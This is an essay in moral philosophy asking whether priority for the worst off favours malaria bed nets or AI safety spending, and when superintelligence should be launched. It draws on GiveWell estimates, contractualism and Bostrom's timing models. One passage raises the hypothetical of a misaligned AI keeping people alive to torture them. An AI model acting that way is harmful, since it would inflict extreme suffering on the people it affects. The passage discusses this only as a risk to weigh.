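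Rüger argues that contractualists should not let their verdicts depend on knowing who would suffer which harm. He imagines a villain who has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the people behind it. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, disfigurement leaves someone at 9.5. If contractualists can see that Zeta is in the weak box, they should save her, because no one else's complaint is nearly as strong as hers.

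If the boxes are opaque, any hostage could be in the weak one. Each hostage's expected value is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualism therefore lets the person in the weak box die. Rüger can't see why the colour of the glass should make this difference. He thinks the ex ante approach brings back the adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid, because it turns one person's death into a small risk for each of 26 people.

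It is also unclear which facts about a person the expectation should use. Suppose a child in the village is called Amina. She may also be "the child whom malaria will kill". Under Guard, Amina can expect 59.945 years, but the child whom malaria will kill can expect 5. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the Pareto principle is not completely defined. A defender of the ex ante rule would have to explain why only some ways of picking out a child count.

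The test result would be a good reason to switch if it changed the expected number of malaria deaths or the chance of an AI catastrophe. It changed neither, because the donor already knew that malaria threatened exactly one child and learned only which child it was. A donor who would buy Guard whichever child was going to die has little reason to switch on learning that it is Amina.

### Less than absolute priority

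Much of the gap between Nets and Guard comes from giving the lowest position all the weight rather than from judging ex post. Mongin and Pivato allow for milder rules, which limit the weight of any one person's position. Suppose the donor looks at each state separately and caps the worst-off child's share of the total weight at *m*. Guard then scores 60 − 55*m* and Nets still score 60 − 55*p*, so Guard wins when *p* exceeds *m*. An equal share would be 1 in 1,000. A donor who gives the worst-off child 100 times that share, a very strong priority, buys Guard once the chance of catastrophe is above 10%.

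Fleurbaey reaches a similar rule by finding, for each state, the level of well-being that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. A donor who dislikes inequality sets this level below the average well-being in that state, then averages the levels over the states. If the donor uses the geometric mean as the level, Guard scores about 59.85 and wins when *p* is above roughly 2.7 in 1,000. Rules of this type match the guardians' wishes whenever everybody shares the same fate, and depend on the final distribution when fates differ. They avoid the odd verdict about the climate without sacrificing 990 children to save one.

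Mongin and Pivato recommend mixing the ex ante and ex post rules because a mixture can favour both fair chances and equal results. Fleurbaey objects that it also combines the drawbacks of both rules. With equal weight on each rule, Guard scores about 32.5 in the village and wins only when *p* is just above 50%.

The strict ex post rule and Fleurbaey's milder ones both treat deaths as less bad when everyone dies together, which matters for AI catastrophe. Ex post rules that score each person separately, with extra weight for the badly off, and then add up the scores do not. For example, two children might each have an even chance of dying at 5 and otherwise live to 60. Their risks could be linked in several ways, but the expected number of deaths is always one.

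| How the risks are linked | Expected position of the worst-off child |
|---|---|
| Exactly one child dies | 5 |
| The risks are independent | 18.75 |
| Both die or both live | 32.5 |

Fleurbaey accepts this ordering. He finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is worse than one that may kill nobody. He admits that preferring a risk of killing everybody to independent risks is less intuitive, but attributes the resistance to a worry that a catastrophe for one generation endangers the next. His model already includes any relevant future people, so the worry should not count twice. For human extinction the worry is serious, though it concerns people not yet born rather than the 1,000 children.

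Ex post rules can also depend on people whom the choice does not affect. Suppose the donor includes a child from the village who died at 5 last year. The lowest position is now 5 in every state under both acts, so the strict ex post rule ranks them equally. Fleurbaey discusses an ex post leximin rule that would break the tie by comparing the average lowest position across states, then the average second-lowest position, and so on. This rule chooses Nets, because the second-lowest position is 5 under Guard and averages 60 − 55*p* under Nets. The tie-break therefore gives the same result as the strict rule did before the dead child was included, and like that rule it would let 990 children die to save one.

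Fleurbaey calls this dependence on unaffected people a serious challenge and proves that it is hard to avoid. Suppose a rule lets a group who share the same fate take any risk that improves their expectations, whatever the position of people the risk doesn't affect. If the rule also never ranks an act below another that has a worse outcome in every state, it must amount to adding up expected utilities with fixed weights, which leaves no room for aversion to inequality. His partial answer is that people do sometimes care about the past, for instance when they want later generations to have at least the standard of living of earlier ones.

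### Rawls's "expectations"

Rawls's wording suggests the ex ante rule, since he states the difference principle in terms of people's "expectations" and "prospects". Two labourers can have the same expectations in his sense even if one later falls ill, so he averages over luck within each position before he looks for the lowest one.

*Pipeline Interventions* (Arunachaleswaran, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models people who start in different circumstances at birth and pass through schools and colleges to jobs, with their chances at each stage depending on where they are. A planner with a limited budget can improve some of those chances. One possible aim is to raise the lowest expected reward of any starting position, so two children from the same neighbourhood count as equally placed, even if only one of them ends up with a good job. The model also has "ex ante" and "ex post" versions, but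 there the terms distinguish a planner who may choose a policy by lottery from one who must settle on a single policy.

If the donor compared starting positions instead of named individuals, the blood test would not change the donor's choice. All 1,000 children belong to the same income class, and the child with the fatal result still belongs to it afterwards. The representative child therefore still expects 59.945 years under Guard, and the donor buys Guard once *p* is above 1 in 1,000. But this rule gives no extra weight to a particular child who is known to be dying. Rawls could accept that in designing institutions, which also have to provide for illness in general, but a donor in the village might not.

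Rawls's concern with complete lives doesn't settle whether to take the minimum before or after the risk is resolved. It requires the donor to count all the years a child lives, but these could be the child's expected years or the years the child actually gets. Nor did Rawls say how to average over different futures for a whole society. Mongin and Pivato point out that he and his critics in the 1970s discussed uncertainty about who one will turn out to be, but overlooked uncertainty about how much a society will have to share, which is the kind an AI catastrophe involves. Mongin and Pivato find some support for the ex post rule in Rawls's remark that the difference principle is a "strongly egalitarian conception", but they settle on a mixture.

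Rawls's parties in the original position also use the overall minimum to compare sets of principles. It can rank those sets because they differ in how bad the worst position can be, whereas the donor's two acts tie on the overall minimum. The ex ante rule, applied to broad social positions, is therefore the closest match to how Rawls describes expectations, but using it to weigh Nets against an AI catastrophe extends his theory to a question he did not consider.

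## Counting deaths from AI in the lives of the poor

If AI killed everyone, it would kill the extremely poor as well, and many of them are children. A donor who cares most about the worst off might therefore conclude that AI safety is the best way to help them, and the two readings of maximin would recommend the same spending after all. The argument runs as follows:

1. If AI causes human extinction, everyone living in extreme poverty dies.
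2. Many of them die as children, and people who die in childhood are among the worst off.
3. Preventing extinction therefore helps the worst off.
4. A given sum spent on AI safety helps them at least as much as the same sum spent on poverty relief.
5. The maximin equity criterion favours whatever helps the worst off most.
6. So the equity criterion favours AI safety, as outcome maximin does.

The conclusion assumes that outcome maximin favours AI safety, although strictly it favours only a programme that removes the danger of extinction. Many people who want to put the worst case first would also fund a programme that only reduced the danger, so it is still worth asking whether concern for the worst off also favours AI safety.

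### How young the victims would be

If humanity went extinct, all the extremely poor would die, by definition. A smaller disaster could harm them more or less than other people.

Whether they would die as children depends on when the catastrophe happens. In the village example it came at once and killed five-year-olds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when a panel of AI experts expects artificial general intelligence, meaning affordable AI that outperforms most skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2039. A child who is two today would be 15 in 2039 and 26 in 2050.

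These dates may be too late. The same experts predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours, and one model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

Death at 26 is a terrible loss, but someone who dies at that age is not among the people with the shortest lives, because millions of children die each year before they are five. A catastrophe in 2050 would also kill the infants of 2050, who don't exist yet, and whether they count is a separate question. Among people alive now, it is plausible that many victims would be children only if the catastrophe comes within about 15 years.

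### What $5,000 buys

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which compares what the same money does for the worst off in each use. The figures for nets are good. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021), which updates its estimates every year, now puts the average cost of saving a life with nets at $5,500 for grants made from 2022 to 2024. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), which it expects to avert 67,000 deaths at about $4,100 each. So $5,000 spent on nets averts roughly one death.

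In Uganda, malaria and the illnesses it worsens kill about 0.64% of unprotected young children each year, according to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023). A net cuts that risk by 51% and works for about two years, so it lowers a child's risk of death by about 0.65 percentage points (0.64% × 0.51 × 2), or about 1 in 150. This costs about $22 for each extra child under five who sleeps under a net.

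In the DRC, unprotected children face a higher risk of dying from malaria, 0.88% a year, but nets wear out in about 18 months. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that nets reduce this risk by 24% to 56% a year, depending on the place. One net would therefore lower a child's risk by between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points over its life. To check that nets work there, GiveWell compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border where only one side had recently received nets, and found that net campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths. GiveWell still calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough".

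Nobody can run a similar test for AI safety, so the price of reducing the risk is much more speculative. As an illustration, suppose that $1 billion cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Then $5,000, one 200,000th of that sum, cuts it by 5 in a billion. Across eight billion people, that averts 40 deaths on average.

Shulman and Thornley give a much less favourable estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. They list measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that the US government could fund for a decade for less than $400 billion. They expect these measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, with a best guess of 0.5.

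| Use of $5,000 | Average number of deaths averted | Fall in one child's risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | about 1 | 6.5 in 1,000, for a child who gets a net |
| AI safety at the illustrative price | 40 | 5 in a billion |
| Shulman and Thornley's measures, best guess | 0.3 | 0.035 in a billion |
| Shulman and Thornley's measures, cautious figure | 0.06 | 0.007 in a billion |

A donor who adds up benefits across people would choose AI safety at the illustrative price, because it would avert 40 deaths for every one that nets avert. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, however, nets save at least three times as many lives per dollar as AI safety. A billion dollars' worth of nets averts about 200,000 deaths, or one for every 40,000 people alive, so AI safety saves more lives if $1 billion cuts the chance of extinction by more than one in 40,000.

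AI safety may well meet that standard. Shulman and Thornley allot at most $10 billion of their budget to AI and most of the rest to biological threats. Suppose the AI work produced only a tenth of their best-guess reduction, or 0.05 percentage points. It would avert 2.5 million deaths on average, at $4,000 each, about as good as nets. But the one-tenth share is a guess, and donors should be much less confident in this result than in the one for nets.

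### One child, or a class of children

The comparison favors nets if the donor looks at each person separately. A net raises a child's chance of surviving by 6.5 in 1,000, more than a million times as much as the same $5,000 would if spent on AI safety at the illustrative price. The 40 deaths averted by AI safety are the sum of tiny gains across eight billion people.

The ex ante version of the equity criterion depends only on the lowest expected position, so it doesn't quite make this comparison. A $5,000 gift buys bed nets for a couple of hundred children, but millions of others in equal danger still have none, so the lowest expectation doesn't change. AI safety slightly raises everyone's expectation, including the worst-off child's. Applied literally, the criterion would therefore favour AI safety however little it achieved.

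A donor can avoid this odd result by giving all the children in equal danger the same chance of a net. About 130 million people live in the areas of the DRC that the net campaigns aim to cover. If 17% of them are under five, the share that GiveWell uses for Uganda, there are about 22 million such children. Averting one death among them lowers each child's risk by about 45 in a billion, compared with 5 in a billion from AI safety at the illustrative price. Nets still reduce the risk more, but the ratio is nine to one rather than a million to one.

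The comparison now depends heavily on the size of the class. With 200 million children in it, nets and AI safety would do equally well. With all 824 million people in extreme poverty, one death averted lowers the average member's risk by only 1.2 in a billion, and AI safety would do better. So a donor who follows Rawls in comparing broad social classes has more reason to fund AI safety than a donor who looks for the children in most danger. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, nets do better in every case, because AI safety would match them only in a class larger than humanity.

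The ex ante criterion therefore favours AI safety at a donor's scale only if the worst-off class is very broad and reducing AI risk costs little. Neither condition seems safe to assume. If early death makes someone badly off, the children most likely to die of malaria are much worse off than the average extremely poor person.

### Justifying the gift to a poor child

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* reaches a similar conclusion without using maximin. Rethink Priorities researches how to do good with limited money, and AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which received GiveWell's grant for the DRC. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author ask what a donor could say to a desperately poor person to justify moving money from malaria nets to preventing extinction.

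They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism. In Scanlon's best-known case, a technician named Jones is receiving painful electric shocks from a television transmitter during the World Cup final. Switching it off would free him but interrupt the match for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones even if millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his.

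Fischer and his co-author argue for bed nets in three steps. They first generalise from the Jones case that preventing a few grave and certain harms matters more than preventing any number of tiny ones. They then extend this to risks. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Protecting the 200 would avert two deaths on average, and protecting Amy would avert half a death. Fischer and his co-author would still help Amy, because her claim is 50 times as strong as anyone else's. Finally, they argue that a gift to AMF lowers some people's risk of death by far more than work on extinction lowers anyone's.

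Here Fischer and his co-author assume the ex ante view of claims, whereas Scanlon judges claims ex post. They reply that the philosopher Emma Curran has defended the same practical conclusion on Scanlon's view, so the choice between the two views may not matter in this case.

They also assume that an effort to prevent extinction might reduce the risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000. They seem to mean a proportion of the existing risk, since they multiply the two figures. If the risk is 10%, each person's chance of dying then falls by only 1 in 100,000. Even a full 1 in 10,000 would be much less than the 65 in 10,000 that a child gains from a net. At the illustrative price, that larger reduction would cost $100 million and avert 800,000 deaths on average, while the same money would avert 20,000 if spent on nets. A contractualist who refuses to add up claims would still choose the nets.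 The main dispute is whether this is a strength of contractualism or a reason to reject it.

Readers pressed this objection in the forum discussion of *If contractualism, then AMF*. One imagined that Mary has a rare disease that is certain to kill her unless she receives a $1 billion cure, which would cost each American about $3. The cure would make her almost certain to survive, while a net gives each child at most a small chance of being saved. The argument therefore seems to favour curing Mary over buying nets that would save well over 100,000 children. If so, contractualism doesn't lead to AMF. Another reader's example raises the same problem as Rüger's hostages. One missile will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and another will kill 1,000 unknown people in large cities. Ex ante contractualists would have to save Bob. A third reader suggested that donors should help people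 they know, even if each dollar does 100 times less good, because the benefit is much more likely to reach a given person.

Fischer accepts that the problem is real and calls it "bad but not a dealbreaker". He thinks every moral theory has some horrible implications, and he prefers to look for actions that several theories support. He adds that a donor can ask which of the charities under serious consideration contractualism favours, rather than which of all possible acts. He was only trying to show that anyone who gives contractualism some credence should probably not put all their money into preventing extinction.

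Fischer also welcomed another reader's suggestion that contractualists could add up claims when the harms are of similar gravity. Many small chances of death could then outweigh Mary's certain death, though no number of ice creams could. This would let contractualists support AMF again, but it might undermine their argument against AI safety. If 8 billion people each face a 5-in-a-billion chance of death, that adds up to 40 expected deaths, and AI safety again does better than nets at the illustrative price. To still favor nets, contractualists would need to count a risk of six in a thousand and ignore one of five in a billion. A threshold could easily fall between those numbers, and people do ignore very small risks in daily life. But a contractualist needs a reason for ignoring them when billions of people face them together.

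Contractualists mainly compare how much each person stands to gain, while the maximin equity criterion compares how badly off people would be. This difference matters little for nets, because the children who gain most are also likely to be among the worst off, but it matters for Mary, who might be a rich woman of 80.

### How large the risk from AI is

Fischer and his co-author concede that work on AI "clearly beats" poverty relief, even for contractualists, if extinction is likely enough and the work makes a large enough difference. They doubt that most people would accept both conditions, because estimates of the risk vary so much.

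The estimates still vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave their estimates in May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

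| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts presumably think extinction is less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, since it is a much narrower event. People who work on these dangers tend to give higher figures. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. This sample isn't neutral, because people who think the risk is small rarely work on reducing it. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade implies a higher average risk per year.

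Medians also don't show how far individuals disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of a 2022 tournament for experts on such risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The middle 90% of their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but nothing has happened that would settle who was right.

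AI safety work can lower a poor child's chance of death by no more than the total risk from AI. In the slow scenario, removing all of the risk up to 2030 would lower that chance by at most 0.08 percentage points, about an eighth of what a net does. In the rapid scenario, removing all of it could lower the chance by up to one point, which is more than a net does. So Fischer's first condition, that the risk is high enough, is now plausible if AI keeps advancing quickly. His second, about how much difference the work makes, fails for almost any private donor, who could remove only a tiny part of the risk. A government might be able to remove more.

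### A whole percentage point for everyone

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a company release a powerful AI system before safety tests are complete. Waiting would cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, but the government would lose tax revenue that it would otherwise have spent on a bed net for every young child in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

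On average, waiting averts 80 million deaths. Malaria kills about 610,000 people a year, so even ending it completely would take more than a century to prevent as many. A government that adds up benefits would clearly choose to wait.

The ex ante criterion now also favors waiting. Every child in the DRC gains one chance in 100 from waiting, compared with about one in 150 from a net. The government doesn't have to add gains across people to reach this result, and could defend the decision to each child's parents. This is the strongest case for saying that the two readings of maximin agree.

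Even here the margin is narrow. At Uganda's malaria rates, sleeping under effective nets until the age of five would raise a newborn's chance of survival by about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the child would gain from waiting. Timing also matters if the government counts years of life. For a two-year-old who would otherwise live to 62, a net has a 0.65% chance of preventing death at two and so adding 60 years, an average gain of 0.39 years. Waiting adds an average of 0.5 years if the catastrophe would have come when the child was 12, but only 0.36 if it would have come at 26. The ex ante criterion therefore favours waiting over a single net only if the catastrophe would come before the child is about 23.

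Shulman and Thornley argue for government action without relying on special concern for the poor or future generations. Using Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, they calculate a risk of global catastrophe of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

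They then apply US agencies' standard method for deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Agencies estimate how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, and from this they derive a value for each life saved on average. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the discounted benefit, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, and the measures cost less than $400 billion. With the best-guess reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than five times the cost.

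The conclusion is robust to errors in the inputs because Shulman and Thornley choose cautious values for almost all of them. The weakest input is the size of the reduction in risk, which they support mainly by asking readers to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. If the figure were one in 10,000, the measures would fail the test on their cautious assumptions.

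But passing this test does not show that the measures are the best way to help the worst off. Agencies can value an American life at $7 million because Americans are rich enough to pay a lot for safety. If we count lives everywhere equally, Shulman and Thornley's measures save a life for between $16,000 and $80,000. That is much less than many American regulations cost per life saved, but it is 3 to 15 times the cost of saving a life with nets. If a government had to choose between the two for its next $5,000 and wanted to help the worst off, it would still buy nets.

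Governments with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend seldom face that choice. If nets could prevent every malaria death at $5,500 each, they would cost about $3.4 billion a year. In practice, the cost per life saved rises as funders move beyond the places with the most malaria, and GiveWell expects this to happen faster as its budget grows. A rich country could pay for every net that would do much good and have nearly all of its catastrophe budget left. The conflict between AI safety and poverty relief is therefore much sharper for a donor with a small sum than for a government that can afford both.

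### Infants who die in either case

The third step of the argument, that preventing extinction helps the worst off, is hardest to defend if the donor judges ex post, because some infant dies within an hour of birth whether or not there is an AI catastrophe. Neither preventing extinction nor providing bed nets helps that infant. The lowest position is the same in every state and under every act, so the strict ex post criterion ranks AI safety and nets equally. This holds both for a donor with $5,000 and for a government that can change everyone's risk by a percentage point.

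Money cannot easily change this. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* gives child mortality rates for 2024 of 40.8 in low- and middle-income countries and 5.1 in high-income ones. If the poorer countries had the same rate as the rich ones, one in eight of their child deaths would still happen.

Breaking the tie by leximin gives erratic results. Suppose one baby dies at birth, another dies at a month old, and a two-year-old will die of malaria without a net. An AI catastrophe this week would kill many healthy newborns, so the second-shortest life would last a few days instead of a month. Making the catastrophe slightly less likely therefore raises the expected length of the second-shortest life, while the net changes only the third-shortest. An ex post leximin rule would favor AI safety even if it reduced the risk by only one in a trillion. Without the baby who dies at a month, the second-shortest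 life would be the two-year-old's, and the same rule would favor the net, yet that baby's death is no reason to switch from one charity to the other.

The tie also depends on early death being the worst that can happen to anyone. Fischer and his co-author consider that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, might keep people alive to torture them. They accept that lowering someone's risk of 50 years of torture from 0.02% to 0.01% could matter more than lowering someone else's risk of death from 20% to 10%. They still favour nets, because the AI would have to be very powerful and misaligned in a very particular way, and because they find it hard to imagine giving this reason to a child with malaria.

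A strict ex post donor could not dismiss the possibility so easily. A state in which AI tortures someone for decades has a far lower minimum than one in which an infant dies at birth, so making that state any less likely raises the average minimum, whereas a net does not. But this is a reason to prevent torture rather than extinction, and it would support AI safety work only to the extent that the work makes such a future less likely.

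## Counting what the worst off could gain from advanced AI

So far we have considered AI only as a danger to the poor. But advanced AI might also cure the diseases that kill them or make them much richer, in which case slowing it down would delay these benefits. The two readings of maximin can therefore have different implications for how fast to build AI, as well as for where to give money. Outcome maximin implies that we shouldn't launch a system that might kill everyone, whereas concern for the worst off can be a reason to launch it sooner.

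In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes an argument for speed that includes concern for the worst off. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares the launch to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will soon die without surgery. Other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them, including ageing.

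### Launching now or never

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. In his calculations, extinction is therefore bad only because it would kill everyone now alive.

His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that new medicine lowers everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk for ever would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

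(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

More generally, let *L*₀ and *L*₁ be the years a person can expect without a launch and after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of those years. The launch is a good bet for that person when the risk *x* is below 1 − *q*₀*L*₀/(*q*₁*L*₁). If success raised expected years from 40 to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it also doubled the quality of life, the limit would be 67%.

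Waiting might make the launch safer, so Bostrom also models when to launch. In his model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying of ordinary causes. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for existing people is 9.4 years, which brings the risk down to about 19%. After that, they would lose more years of life to ordinary deaths than the extra safety would save. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is only eight months.

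Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. Valuing future years 3% less for each year of delay lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. Assuming that life after success is twice as good shortens it to 6.7. Giving less weight to extra years in a life that is already long raises it to 8.4.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system. In many versions of the model, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

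### Priority for people who cannot wait

The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill may die before a later, safer launch. Someone whose life is hard has less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worse off, as prioritarians do, makes the best date earlier than if everyone counted equally.

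Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, and so have less reason to wait for a safer launch. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and he holds that the gap in average remaining years is much smaller but does not close. Even if he is right about the average, a healthy five-year-old in a poor country may well have more years left than a retired person in a rich one, and so more reason to wait.

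It also matters how length of life affects who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers four measures.

| Measure | Who counts as worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years remaining | People who will die soon, who are often old | Earlier |
| Years already lived | The young | Later |
| Total years of life | People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
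| "Full cup" | People who may die before about 70 | Later |

Bostrom rejects counting only the years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived fewer years so far. If we count total years of life instead, their claims are equal, since both would die at 30 without the treatment.

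The total-years measure gives different results in rich and poor countries. In rich countries, Bostrom expects people now aged about 80 to have the shortest total lives, apart from the few who die early, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and people much older than 80 have already lived longer. Giving priority to people with the shortest lives therefore favours the old, who need an early launch. In poor countries, many newborns die, while anyone who has reached adulthood has survived the most dangerous years. Bostrom says it is not obvious how these effects add up. This is a serious gap because total years is the measure closest to Rawls's concern with complete lives, and the people worst off by that measure are mostly in poor countries.

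On the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond that age. The old then have little to gain from a launch, and the young could lose years that matter a great deal. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, and superintelligence might remove those. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

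His case against the view shows that extra decades in good health could be valuable to an 80-year-old, but not that they matter as much as the decades a child would lose. One can accept that life after 70 is worth having and still give more weight to reaching 70.

### The risk a poor person has reason to take

The table applies the two models to a poor adult who has 30 years left instead of 40. The third column shows the highest risk at which launching now gives the person more expected years than never launching. The waits assume that the risk falls by a tenth each year.

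| Years left without a launch | Years left after success | Highest acceptable risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 10% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% | None | 9.4 years |
| 30 | 1,400 | 98% | None | 7.2 years |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 4.2 years | 19.5 years |
| 30 | 60 | 50% | None | 13.5 years |
| 30 | 40 | 25% | 4.8 years | 20.1 years |

A simple example illustrates Bostrom's prioritarian argument. If success would leave everyone with 60 years to live, a poor person who now has 30 years left has reason to accept a risk of death of up to 50%, while someone with 40 years left has reason to accept only up to 33%. The poor person also does better with an earlier launch.

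But if success gives the poor person only 40 years, because the new treatments are expensive or slow to arrive, the highest acceptable risk falls to 25%. The best wait is then slightly longer than for the person with 40 years left who gains 20. So whether poverty is a reason for haste depends on how much of the gain reaches the poor.

These thresholds assume that people care only about their average number of years. At a risk of 50%, the person with 30 years left faces a coin flip between 60 years and immediate death. Bostrom observes that few people would accept such a gamble. He allows for this with a curve from health economics on which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. If we apply that curve to fixed lengths of life, the poor person's threshold falls from 50% to about 40%, and the 25% threshold falls to about 19%.

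Poverty relief would also lower the risk that a poor person has reason to accept. Suppose better health care and nutrition raised the person's remaining years from 30 to 40 without any new AI. If a successful launch would still bring 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would drop from 50% to 33%. Poor people have reason to take a large gamble partly because they haven't received cheap help that already exists.

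### How the two rules judge a launch

Suppose everyone in the world is the same age, and half of them are poor and have 30 years left, while the other half are rich and have 40. A successful launch would give everyone 60 years. If the risk that the launch kills everyone is 45%, launching gives each person an expected 33 years, so the poor gain three years on average and the rich lose seven. Launching is better by the ex ante equity criterion, because the lowest expectation rises from 30 to 33, but worse by the sum of expected years, because the average falls from 35 to 33.

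The verdicts can reverse if success gives the poor only 40 years and the rich 60. At a risk of 28%, the poor can expect 28.8 years and the rich 43.2. The average rises from 35 to 36, but the lowest expectation falls from 30 to 28.8, so the launch now fails the equity criterion.

Under outcome maximin, only the state in which the launch kills everyone matters. No one then has any years left, whereas without a launch the poor have 30 and the rich 40. The rule therefore rules out the launch in both cases, and would do so even if the risk were one in a trillion, or if success meant 1,400 years for everyone.

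The same rule always favours more delay if the donor values outcomes by total years lived. The worst result of launching ten years from now is that everybody dies then, which is less bad than everybody dying today. Waiting an eleventh year improves the worst case again, even if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. The only exception is when some other disaster could kill everyone tomorrow whatever people do about AI. The rule then ranks all launch dates equally, as Bostrom's older objection to maximin implies.

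The equity criterion has an equally extreme result if "worst off" means having the fewest years left. Suppose a patient will die in two years, and a successful launch would give everyone 60 years. Even if the launch had a 90% chance of killing everyone, it would raise the patient's life expectancy from two years to six, so the criterion would favour it despite over seven billion expected deaths. If the donor looks at complete lives instead, the worst-off people alive today are newborns who will die within days, and no realistic launch date can help them.

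Bostrom avoids this problem because he gives the worse off extra weight but not absolute priority. A prioritarian could give each of the patient's years several times the normal weight and still refuse to risk everyone else's life for those years.

### The critics and Bostrom's replies

*Future people.* The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out everyone who might live later, although his earlier work did much to make philosophers care about them. Readers made the same complaint on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One reader calculated how much the omission matters. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, launching on the best date gives existing people about 1,120 expected years. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations,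 they could wait 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. That is a fair way to do philosophy, but in the reader's test even a modest concern for later generations changes the answer a great deal, so the dates in the paper are not suitable as advice.

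Another reader called the assumed gain of 1,400 years arbitrary, and said that a million or a billion years would have favoured an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, but said he chose it to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI is very risky. He added that in the fuller models even a lifespan of a billion years would not always favour an immediate launch. A calculation in which people discount future years by 3% a year supports this. The highest acceptable risk for someone with 40 years left is about 44% when success brings 1,400 years, and only about 45% when it brings a billion.

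It would be more damaging if success brought far less, as in the rows for 40 and 60 years, or if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom says a breakthrough against ageing that does not need a full launch could make a delay of 50 years worthwhile. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In reply to someone else, Bostrom said that progress against ageing has been slow so far, though less advanced AI might speed it up.

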